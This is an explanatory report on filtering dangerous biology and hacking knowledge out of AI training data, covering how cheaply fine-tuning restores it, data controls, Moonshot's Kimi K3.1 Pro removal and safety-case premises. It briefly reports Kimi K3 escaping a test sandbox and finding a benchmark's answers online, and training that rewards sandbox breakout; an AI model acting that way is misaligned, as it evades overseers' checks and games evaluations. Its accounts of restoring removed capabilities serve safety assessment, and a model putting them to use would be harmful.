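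On the genomes used for fine-tuning, the median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16. On 12 genomes that the model had not trained on, it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55. A comparison model, fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, scored 3.73 on the same 12 genomes, which was not a statistically significant difference. Most of what the model learned was therefore specific to the genomes used for fine-tuning.

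The fine-tuned model showed some sign of a more general ability, doing slightly better than chance at recognising mutations that help an unseen virus escape the immune system. It scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the original Evo 2 did no better than guessing. A model built for this task scored 0.8. Black and colleagues had limited computing power and had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, so their results may understate what fine-tuning can recover.

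Neither group had an unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so neither could measure what share of the missing ability it restored. Their results suggest that an attacker who has data on the target virus or its close relatives can restore some of that ability for a few dollars, and that extra computing is a poor substitute for such data.

### Is data the real obstacle?

If computing costs so little, the attacker's main problems are skill and data. How hard the data is to get depends on who holds it. Much of the data in these experiments was public, and people who register can get the WMDP biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used. For material like this, a filter adds little more than the work of collecting and preparing the files.

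The developer also has a copy of the dangerous documents. Filtering collects them in one place, so the developer has to guard or delete the collection. Researchers who test recovery face a similar problem. Maiwald and colleagues did not release their model weights, the removed data or the fine-tuning code, and Black and colleagues left some details out of their published methods.

Data that nobody has published yet is easier to control. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for new data about pathogens. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The rules become stricter for data that is more likely to help an AI model predict or design dangerous viruses. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the main concern is data that links viral genetics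 to traits such as transmissibility.

For especially sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, where approved researchers run their code on the data without downloading the data, and only checked results may leave. If someone trains a model on highly hazardous data there, the weights must stay inside too. Health researchers already use such environments for patient records, for instance through OpenSAFELY in England, but not for large AI training runs. Fordham University's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons* likens the approach to existing policies that protect people's privacy when researchers use their genetic data.

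Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data needed for adversarial fine-tuning would make open model releases less worrying. These controls and filtering depend on each other, because an attacker who can download the removed data can largely undo the filtering by fine-tuning on it, and restricting the data does little if an open-weight model has already learned from it.

The protein results give this plan some support. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models learned little about one virus family from the others, which they call encouraging for data controls. But the Evo 2 results suggest that the restrictions would also have to cover close relatives.

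In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 66 DNA and RNA models on tasks involving viruses and found that the variety of species in the training data mattered more than the number of parameters. A small model they trained on more varied data did 67.5% better than the original version. The tasks included classifying viruses and predicting their hosts, so the result does not directly show what an attacker would need.

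One weakness of the plan is that it assumes measurements of what viruses do are more dangerous than their genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise well enough from such data. The protein experiment adds to this doubt, because fine-tuning on sequences without laboratory measurements raised the filtered model's average performance on mutations to that of the unfiltered model. The plan puts sequences from viruses that infect eukaryotes in level 1, the lowest restricted level, and a great many of these sequences are already public.

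However, the restored ability was limited. Even the unfiltered protein model's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.26 with results from viral experiments, so good laboratory measurements might still help an attacker a great deal. In that case, restricting those measurements would be worthwhile even though the sequences are available.

How much data an attacker needs also matters. Black and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had tested this for DNA models. If recovery takes hundreds of thousands of examples, a partial leak may do little harm, but if a few hundred are enough, access controls would have to be almost perfect. Capable AI assistants will probably make it easier to collect, clean and label such data, but they cannot look up measurements that nobody has shared.

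Data controls would also have gaps by design. Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because doctors and vaccine developers need it quickly. That is sensible, but nobody can recall the data once it is public, and people can then use it to fine-tune any filtered open-weight model they have already downloaded.

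## Does the inability carry over to the next model?

When a developer pretrains a new model from scratch, the weights start out random, so the old model's lack of virology knowledge has no effect on what the new one learns. The developer can reuse only the filtering procedure, such as the keyword list, the classifier and its cut-off. A designed inability can therefore stop mattering without any attack, because the developer may release a successor that has the capability.

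Developers often save money by continuing to train the old weights instead of starting from scratch. The new model then starts with the same gap in its knowledge, but further training can fill it. In small models, tens of dollars' worth of training on the removed material restored much of what filtering had kept out, and developers spend vastly more than that on further training. If the new data includes the removed material, a developer can accidentally undo its own filtering.

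The procedure can also go out of date. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from existing papers, so the list cannot include terms that scientists coin later. A developer that reuses an old list on newer text will probably catch a smaller share of what it wants to remove.

### Where the subject can get back in

New models usually train on a newer copy of the web, which includes documents written after the developer built its filter. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026) gives the example of detailed post-mortems of a recent incident involving OpenAI. Future models will train on these unless developers filter them out, and it is unclear how much they would help a model misbehave. People write such reports for defenders, so a filter built to recognise attack material may well let them through.

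Models can also gain a capability during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which developers train on a smaller amount of selected text, often code or science. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, found that its models had learned hacking skills partly from security content mixed into its general mid-training data.

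Moonshot traced the rest of the skill to reinforcement learning, which included security tasks. A document filter does not screen these tasks, so the developer has to check them separately. Even removing everything labelled "security" may not be enough, because an ordinary coding task with a hole in its sandbox, the environment meant to contain the model, could reward the model for breaking out during training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, escaped from a test sandbox and found a benchmark's answers online.

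A developer can also bring the subject back by training on text that an unfiltered model wrote. O'Brien has the impression that recent reports on open models describe heavy use of such text and of distillation. Microsoft trained its MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation and with little AI-generated text, so a developer can largely avoid both. AI-generated text already on the web is harder to avoid. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) expect it to make up a growing share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use.

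Distillation probably transfers some abilities much better than others. In July 2026, the US government accused Moonshot of secretly distilling an Anthropic model to build K3, though the allegation remains unproven (OECD, *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason K3 was weak at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. This would make sense if the teacher model refused most requests for exploits, because the student model would then have few to copy. Lee and colleagues relied on the same effect when they distilled an unlearned model to leave its hidden knowledge behind. But a student can still learn general coding skill from a teacher that refuses to hack, and that skill is useful for hacking.

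Finally, developers sometimes merge models by averaging or otherwise combining their weights. Suppose one team fine-tunes a filtered model on security papers and another fine-tunes it on accounting. Merging the two versions could give the combined model some security knowledge. A text filter would not catch this, because merging involves no text. The developer would need to know the training history of every model it merged, or test the result.

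Moonshot's findings are direct evidence about mid-training and reinforcement learning. The concern that capability could return through new crawls, synthetic text or merging is based here on how training works, so it is less clear how much would return.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, about three months after K3. The company had noticed that its models became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it scaled up the later stages of training. Because it planned to publish the weights, it removed security-related data from mid-training and reinforcement learning but kept the general coding tasks.

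Moonshot then tested the result on an internal benchmark, which Maier describes. Each task concerns a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It succeeds if it can make the program run code of its own choosing, with the program's protections switched on, within three attempts. Constantin gives the scores:

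| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal took back about a sixth of the gain between the two generations:

gain without the removal = 90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2 points

share taken back = (90.5 − 81.0) ÷ 57.2 = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17%

This fraction somewhat understates the effect, because scores bunch up near the top of a test. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, which is unrealistic, the scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 13% for K3, 54% for K3.1 Pro without the removal and 43% for the released model. On that scale, the removal reversed about 28% of the gain. It also doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5% to 19%.

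Either way, the released model is far better at this kind of hacking than the one it replaced. If the 57.2-point gain had come steadily over the three months between releases, the removal would have set the model back by two to four weeks. Progress is not that steady, but the calculation shows roughly how small the delay was compared with the pace of improvement.

### Why the removal had so little effect

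Part of the explanation may be that Moonshot AI began the removal late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The removal therefore could not undo anything K3 had already learned about security during pretraining. Rathi and Radford found filtering much less effective when it began partway through pretraining, and Moonshot's removal began even later.

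General skill probably matters more. K3.1 Pro gained 47.7 points over K3 even with the security data removed, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as ordinary coding practice or security material that the removal missed. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes K3's lag behind the best closed models more to unreliability over long tasks, including difficulty recovering from setbacks, than to gaps in basic security knowledge. That points towards ordinary practice, since reinforcement learning on any long coding task could improve those skills. A developer could suppress them only by making the model worse at the work customers pay for.

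The test also limits how much missing knowledge can matter, because a model given the source code and a hint has less need to remember how similar flaws work. Removing the data might make a larger difference when a model has to choose a target and find an unknown flaw by itself.

Another benchmark shows how much the target matters. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested K3 on ExploitBench, which, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working exploit. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 scored 32%, almost the same as on Moonshot's test. But it did not get its own code to run on any of the 41 tasks, all of which involved a component of the Chrome browser, so its whole score came from partial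 progress. The strongest comparison models succeeded on an average of 20 tasks. A score of about a third therefore included working attacks on Moonshot's test but none on ExploitBench, and the effect of the removal might differ just as much on a harder target.

The scores also do not measure tamper resistance. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro could fine-tune it on security material, and a model that already solves 81% of the tasks may need little such training to reach 90%. The scores also combine the effects of cleaning up mid-training and dropping the reinforcement-learning tasks, which another developer would want to know separately before copying the method.

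The comparison is still valuable because K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, while the largest models in the controlled scaling experiments had 5 billion, and because Moonshot measured the effect against a version trained without the removal. Moonshot found that the removal made the model less able, but the released model does not have a designed inability in any useful sense.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says the removal moved K3.1 Pro from 4.8 points above DeepSeek's open model to 4.7 points below it, and that closed models available to the public for at least three months are still ahead. But this limit depends on what other models can do, so it rises as they improve, and a later Kimi could be much better at hacking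 and still meet it.

### Will developers keep filtering?

Developers already filter pretraining data heavily for quality, but Mohri and colleagues found a reason to filter less. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the sample. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the data many times if necessary.

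Filtered data was better for the smallest models, but the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions for models with 330 million parameters or more. Bad text did surprisingly little harm to the larger models. They even learned from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process junk in parts of the network that do not interfere with the rest.

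Applying this to the largest training runs requires a long extrapolation. With a larger collection of text, it takes a larger model and more training before the unfiltered version gives better results than the filtered one. For a 240-trillion-token collection from Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that this would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, which is 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The models they tested had at most 7 billion parameters and were all dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each token, and such models may be more sensitive to bad data.

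None of the five filters was a safety filter, and quality filters discard far more data than safety filters do. One of the standard quality filters removed about 98% of the tokens in the sample, while the strong biology filter removed only about 8% of the documents. Neither the biology filter nor Anthropic's weapons filter did much harm to general ability. A developer running short of data could keep a narrow safety filter with little loss of data or general ability, and would gain much more data by relaxing its quality filter.

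But relaxing the quality filter makes safety filtering harder. The quality-filtered version of the full collection has about 3.8 trillion tokens, so a developer that wanted to use all 240 trillion would have to screen about 63 times as much text. If the safety filter missed the same share of dangerous documents as before, more of them would get into the training data. Much of the extra text would also be blogs and forum posts, on which the biology keyword list has been tested least. The result with shuffled pages suggests that a large model could also learn something from badly garbled copies of a dangerous paper, which a keyword search would still flag but a classifier trained on readable papers might miss.

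The usefulness of the removed material is probably a stronger reason to stop filtering than any shortage of data. Every software company needs to find flaws in its own code, while few customers need to know how to enhance a virus. Moonshot itself argues that open models improve security by helping organisations inspect old software that gets little attention, and removing more security data would weaken that argument. A developer that filters also risks losing security-minded customers to one that does not.

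Governments may press developers to keep the inability in later models. AsiaOne reports that a week before the K3.1 Pro announcement, China proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting the export of tools that use AI to find security flaws. The draft was still open for comment in late October. Such rules would give a Chinese developer a legal reason to keep hacking skill out of models it releases abroad, and that reason may last longer than a voluntary principle.

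### How much developers disclose

Moonshot disclosed the stages at which it removed data, the kind of test it used and the score of a comparison model. As Maier notes, it gave no details of the training data or the amount of computation, so it is impossible to tell how much text the company removed or how it decided what counted as security-related. According to NVIDIA's catalogue entry for K3, the underlying model, the original model card does not disclose the specific pretraining datasets or how Moonshot collected and labelled them. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether K3 was filtered at all before the removal that made the news.

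A developer can also truthfully report that it filters its training data while filtering less than before. Anthropic's experimental filter, for instance, had an adjustable threshold. A successor model could use the same classifier with a looser threshold, and its documentation could still describe the filtering in the same words. Readers therefore need the new model's score alongside that of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

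Such comparisons are expensive for pretraining because the developer would have to pay for its largest training run twice. Moonshot could afford one because it changed only the later stages of training and both versions could start from the same K3 weights. Other developers could do the same for their own later training. For pretraining, they would probably have to compare much smaller models and hope that the effect carries over to the full-sized one.

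Moonshot's openness may be an exception among open-weight developers. O'Brien, who led the biology experiments, wrote in autumn 2026 that these developers were "only now barely investing" in filtering, which O'Brien considers the simplest approach but a limited one. They also have little research to draw on. Rathi and Radford, reviewing the field in January 2026, cited only a couple of studies that used classifiers to filter out dangerous capabilities and described the method as otherwise mostly neglected.

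### What changes around released weights

A released model does not acquire new knowledge, but an attacker's resources can improve. Computing gets cheaper, which lowers the already small cost of recovery. Scientists publish new data, some of which would be useful for adversarial fine-tuning. Attack methods improve too. Rosati and colleagues published their rescaling results fourteen months after the biology experiment, which weakened the published evidence of the filtered model's resistance even though the model had not changed.

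AI assistants have also changed what a person can do with information that the model itself lacks. O'Brien now thinks the original paper relied too much on the chatbots of 2025 when it offered reassurance about users who supply the missing material themselves. O'Brien knows how to code but still gets a lot of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, a person who already has the right papers might gain a lot from an agent that can act on them. O'Brien also worries that the paper was too optimistic, and expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

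That prediction applies more to new models than to old ones, because a released model's own reasoning ability is fixed. Even with better tools, a model that was poor at combining twenty papers in 2025 will probably remain poor at it. An attacker could have a capable new assistant prepare the data and fine-tune the old model, but would often do better to use the new assistant for the harmful task itself, unless its safeguards prevented that.

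An old model's inability is more likely to become irrelevant than to be broken. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long hacking tasks. Closed models began to solve some of the tasks in early 2026, and by the summer Irregular found that K3, an open model, could too. If a developer had filtered security material out of an open model in 2025, users could have downloaded a more capable one within months.

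Sometimes a comparable model with the removed knowledge is already public. OLMo-2 7B, which is about the same size as the models in the biology experiment, scored higher on WMDP-Bio than even the unfiltered twin. Someone who wanted a small model with that knowledge had no reason to spend even $50 restoring the filtered one. The filter could reduce the risk only if developers of comparable open models also filtered their data, and kept doing so with each new release.

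## What can a safety case claim from designed inability?

A developer cannot show that a model is safe just by showing that it deleted some documents. The deletion matters only if it stops people from using the model to cause the harm in question, and that conclusion needs five premises:

1. Causing the harm takes certain knowledge that the attacker lacks.
2. The developer kept that knowledge out of the model to a measured degree.
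3. The model cannot derive the missing knowledge.
4. Nobody supplies it in the prompt.
5. Restoring it would cost more than the relevant attacker will spend.

All five premises have to hold. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each and the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be about 59% confident in the whole argument (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). To be 95% confident in the whole, the reviewer would need to be about 99% confident in each premise. In practice the doubts are correlated, because better reasoning helps a model both to derive missing knowledge and to use what a prompt supplies. If a premise is false, the developer can no longer use this argument to rule out the harm, though the harm may still not happen.

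| Premise | Main evidence | Event that would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm takes this knowledge | Experts' breakdown of the harm into steps; trials with people | Someone finds a route that does not need it |
| The model lacks it | The filter's error rate; comparison with an unfiltered twin | Further training, especially on unscreened data |
| The model cannot derive it | Tests with long reasoning and tools; checks of the model's internal activity | More reasoning training, or more computation per answer |
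| Nobody supplies it | Tests with relevant papers in the prompt; limits on search | The model gets a search tool, or someone publishes the missing material |
| Restoring it costs too much | Fine-tuning attacks by the evaluator, priced in computing and data | A cheaper attack, a public dataset or a public copy of the restored model |

### Where each premise is weakest

The claim that the harm requires certain knowledge is only as reliable as the list of ways to cause it. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to think of every way. They recommend that independent experts also write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, an idea from Haddon-Cave's analysis of the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft. For a filtered model, these experts would look for steps in causing the harm that require no specialist text, and would probably find many in hacking. In *Open Technical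 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) leave open whether filtering can limit dangerous skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as attack and defence are in cybersecurity.

Showing that the model lacks the knowledge is hard because, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, a filter has to find nearly all the examples that produce a capability. If the capability remains after training, the developer has to correct the data and train again. Casper and colleagues add that the developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run. By then the developer has a strong financial reason to accept a disappointing result.

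Later training can also weaken a filter's effect, even if the new data is harmless. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes image generators trained on data with different amounts of unsafe material. Fine-tuning them on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe output in every case. Training the filtered biology models on ordinary encyclopaedia text had no such effect, perhaps because producing unsafe images is closer to a propensity than to precise knowledge. A developer can't assume its model will behave like the biology models, so it should repeat its tests after each round of fine-tuning.

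The same image experiments illustrate the problem of derivation, because generators trained without any unsafe images still produced some. The rate was 23.1% in a test with real training images instead of synthetic ones. A generator can presumably combine harmless things it has seen into an unsafe image. Casper and colleagues write that no practical theory yet predicts which capabilities will emerge from a given set of data. Testers can therefore report only that a model failed to derive the knowledge under the conditions they tried.

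The premise about prompts is false from the start for many products, because the model can search the web and filtered models can use what they read. The developer could instead use a weaker premise, that a model without background knowledge uses search poorly. This is plausible, since human experts search their own field better than novices do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of it in large models.

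The estimated effort needed to restore the knowledge depends on which attacks the evaluators tried. O'Brien and colleagues say that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Casper and colleagues note that defences added after pretraining have often held up much less well when other researchers tested them than when the people who proposed them did. They also list attacks, such as merging models, deleting some of the weights or storing them less precisely, that researchers have not tried against tamper-resistant training methods.

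A safety case should also base the attacker's budget on the most capable person who might share a restored model, not on a typical user, because one person can share the model with everyone else. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) raise the same risk in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

### Why the design argument still needs tests

A test directly measures whether a model fails on the questions asked. Filtering gives some reason to expect failure on untested questions too, because the relevant material was removed from the training data. It also makes deliberate underperformance less worrying, since a model cannot hide knowledge it does not have. But both advantages depend on the filter having worked, which only tests can show.

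OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025. According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found that one implementation of filtering was ineffective when applied to these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recounts that OpenAI also fine-tuned the models adversarially and reported that they did not reach its high capability thresholds. The evidence of inability therefore came from the fine-tuning test, and a safety case that relied on the filter would have been wrong about the cause.

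Evaluators can fine-tune a filtered model to test whether it lacks an ability or to measure how much training restores that ability, and they need to report the two results separately. For the first purpose, they train the model on examples that show how to do the task but leave out the missing knowledge. If the model then succeeds, it either already had some of the knowledge or worked it out, so the argument from designed inability fails. For the second, they train it on the removed documents. Because this teaches the model the subject, success measures the training needed to restore the ability and does not show that the filter failed.

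Under the strict standard of Clymer and colleagues, an open-weight model that easily relearns the subject would not count as incapable. They treat supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good performance, as the best available check. If a model still fails after this training, that is strong evidence of inability, but only for the strategies that the examples cover.

The tests also need to be independent of the filter. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance, before testing, that a model is dangerous, and m the chance that the test misses a dangerous model. If a harmless model always passes, then:

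chance that a model which passes is dangerous = p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

| Case | Before the test (p) | Missed by the test (m) | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 20% | 10% | 2.4% |
| Filtered model, independent test | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Filtered model, test with the filter's blind spots | 5% | 50% | 2.6% |

If the test is independent of the filter, filtering cuts the remaining risk to about a fifth. The benefit disappears if the test and the filter were based on the same list of topics, because the test will then tend to miss whatever the filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues took both their filter's keywords and their main test from the WMDP project. That is reasonable in research, but a safety case would need questions from experts who had not seen the filter's definition of the subject.

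The calculation also suggests that filtering is a poor substitute for testing. In this example, an untested filtered model is more likely to be dangerous (5%) than an unfiltered model that has passed testing (2.4%). Different numbers could reverse that order, but a developer rarely knows how much filtering has lowered the risk until someone tests the model.

### Stronger evidence or only more margin?

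Engineers have a general reason to prefer designed inability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that the first and most important step in risk management is to change the product's inherent characteristics. A machine with no exposed blade is safer than one with a warning label, and a model that never learned a dangerous subject similarly seems safer than one that refuses to discuss it. However, the paper also questions how far developers can control frontier models through their training data. Filtering data is less certain than removing a blade, because developers can't reliably predict what a filter will do to a model.

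A sceptic could reply that filtering only lowers a model's score, so the safety case is still an ordinary argument from testing, with slightly more margin below the danger level. The Kimi K3.1 Pro release fits this description, since removing security data set the model back by only a few weeks of progress. If a filter halves the length of hacking task a model can complete, the developer gains one doubling time, or about 3.6 months at the current rate.

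Which view is right depends mostly on the kind of knowledge. If the model lacks an arbitrary measurement that few people have, and the developer keeps the weights, designed inability is stronger evidence than a failed test and could last through several increases in model size. For skills that a model can learn from ordinary coding or mathematics, the sceptic is largely right. Most real harms require both kinds of knowledge, so a safety case should say which steps the filter is supposed to block. Removing a hard-to-find fact that one essential step depends on may be worth more than making the model slightly worse at every step.

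### One model, two kinds of release

Suppose a developer has filtered papers on making viruses more dangerous out of a model's training data. The figures in this example are invented. The model scores well below the level of concern. Evaluators spend $5,000 on computing to fine-tune it on permitted biology, and it stays below that level. They then fine-tune it on the removed papers, and $300 of computing is enough to reach it. The developer can either offer the model through an interface or publish the weights.

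| Premise | Behind an interface | As open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The harm takes this knowledge | The same | The same |
| The model lacks it | The developer controls all further training | True of the original copy, but users can train theirs on anything |
| The model cannot derive it | The developer limits tools and computation | Users choose both |
| Nobody supplies it | The developer can screen prompts and restrict search | False for anyone who has the material |
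| Restoring it costs too much | Users cannot change the weights | True only of people without the removed papers |

For the interface, the developer might write:

> Until 5 June 2027, version 1.0 of this model, without fine-tuning access or open web search, will not bring a person with a biology degree and $10,000 up to the level of a trained virologist on the listed tasks. This assumes that the weights stay secret and that the screening works as tested.

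For the open weights, the claim has to be narrower:

> A person with $5,000 for computing at December 2026 prices, but none of the removed papers, cannot use the listed attack methods to raise this model to the level of concern on the listed tests. The claim does not cover anyone who has the papers or can put their contents in a prompt. The company will review the claim by 5 March 2027 but cannot withdraw the model.

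The interface claim is partly what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, because it relies on screening and secrecy. Filtering still helps, because a user who gets past the screening reaches a model that is less able to help them. If the weights were stolen, the screening would be lost but some of the benefit of filtering would remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there were no known cases of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

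The attacker's budget matters most for the open release. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, describes an outside attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. This definition covers stealing a model, but a safety case could use it for fine-tuning too. In the published experiments, attackers who already had the data needed at most a little over $100 of computing. Even if they also had to spend as much on data as WMDP cost to create, they would be well within the €1 million. No published filter would support a claim that a model's inability would withstand such a group.

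Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set more cautious triggers for evaluating open-weight models, because they lose central control after release. They add that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. This makes a safety claim about an open-weight model easier to defend when it covers only amateurs, but doesn't help when it must also cover the well-resourced attackers a government would worry about most.

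The developer could also release the model through the interface before publishing the weights, and use that stage to observe users' prompts and the tools they connect. Casper and colleagues describe selling fine-tuning access as another intermediate step, and suggest leaving the training data unrestricted so that the developer sees realistic misuse. This would test the restoration premise while the developer could still withdraw the model. However, a serious attacker who knew the weights were coming would have good reason to wait for them.

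A review date is still useful after an open release, even though the release can't be undone. If the claim no longer holds, the developer can warn others and hold back a successor that relies on the same argument. Hosting sites can remove the model, which would stop some casual users but not anyone who already has a copy.

### Filtering among other safeguards

O'Brien and colleagues treat filtering as one layer in a defence-in-depth strategy, in which each safeguard is meant to catch what another misses. This works best when the layers fail for different reasons. An open-weight model is protected mainly by the safeguards built into its weights. In the biology experiment, an attack that combined fine-tuning with putting the relevant text in the prompt defeated every defence, which suggests that these safeguards may add little against a determined user.

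Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment, which means making a model follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, because an answer that suits a classroom may be wrong elsewhere. Capability control sets limits that apply everywhere, such as never giving detailed guidance on making a pathogen more lethal. They want these limits enforced through the data, the training method and the deployed system, because each has its own weaknesses.

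Separating refusal from inability in a safety case would prevent a common mistake, which is to count a high refusal rate as evidence about what a model can do. The rate is evidence about what the model will do when asked. But an absolute limit on capability also restricts people with a good reason to ask, such as vaccine researchers. This problem is especially serious with data filtering, unless the developer gives trusted users a separate source of the missing information.

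Maiwald and colleagues conclude from their protein experiments that filtering "does not by itself constitute a robust safeguard", and that it may be necessary to control access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. Controlling the data would support the premise that the missing capability is hard to restore, which is the weakest premise in a safety case for an open release. If the data is already public, the remaining option is to restrict access to the model, which means giving up the open release.

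### What official documents ask for

Governments and developers already accept filtering as a safeguard, but the official documents do not treat it as proof of inability. The European Commission's code lists filtering first among its examples of safety measures, and gives the example of removing data that might make a model's written reasoning misleading. Misleading reasoning is a propensity, and the evidence that filtering works is weakest for propensities. Developers must make the measures they choose robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they release the model. A developer that publishes weights therefore can't rely on a test of the unmodified model.

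The code also requires evaluators to try at least as hard to draw out dangerous capabilities as the relevant attackers could, and to consider how likely a safeguard is to become less effective later. The developer must then justify its decision to proceed, state its safety margin and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For a filtered model, those conditions would be the events in the first table, such as new training data, a search tool or an attack that needs fewer resources.

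Developers must update their reports when such a condition occurs, and at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed. This exception fits open-weight models badly, because the weights can stay the same while attacks get easier. The developer would still have to update the report if new developments showed that its risk assessment was materially inaccurate, but someone would have to notice those developments. Clymer and colleagues would have independent auditors monitor the evidence continuously and revoke a certificate once its safety case failed.

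The code allows lighter treatment for a successor that is "similarly safe" to an earlier model. The successor must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and its safeguards must have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. A developer that loosened its filter therefore could not qualify on an unchanged benchmark score alone.

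The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more favourable to filtering, describing the removal of harmful examples from training data as 10 times more effective against adversarial fine-tuning than defences added after training. That figure comes from the biology experiment, and Rathi and Radford found a much smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. But the report also lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence, and says developers should not release such models without extra testing that allows for malicious fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly describes pretraining data as a way to build strong safeguards, but warns that the experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

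Developers' practice is less demanding than these documents. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. A safety framework posted by METR (2025) lists data filtering and staged access as deployment measures, and bases the decision to proceed on measured risk and safety margins. But in August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. For the others, an outside reviewer would have no published evidence for the premise about how much effort it takes to restore the capability. Casper and colleagues also worry that without common tests, developers may adopt superficial safeguards that score well.
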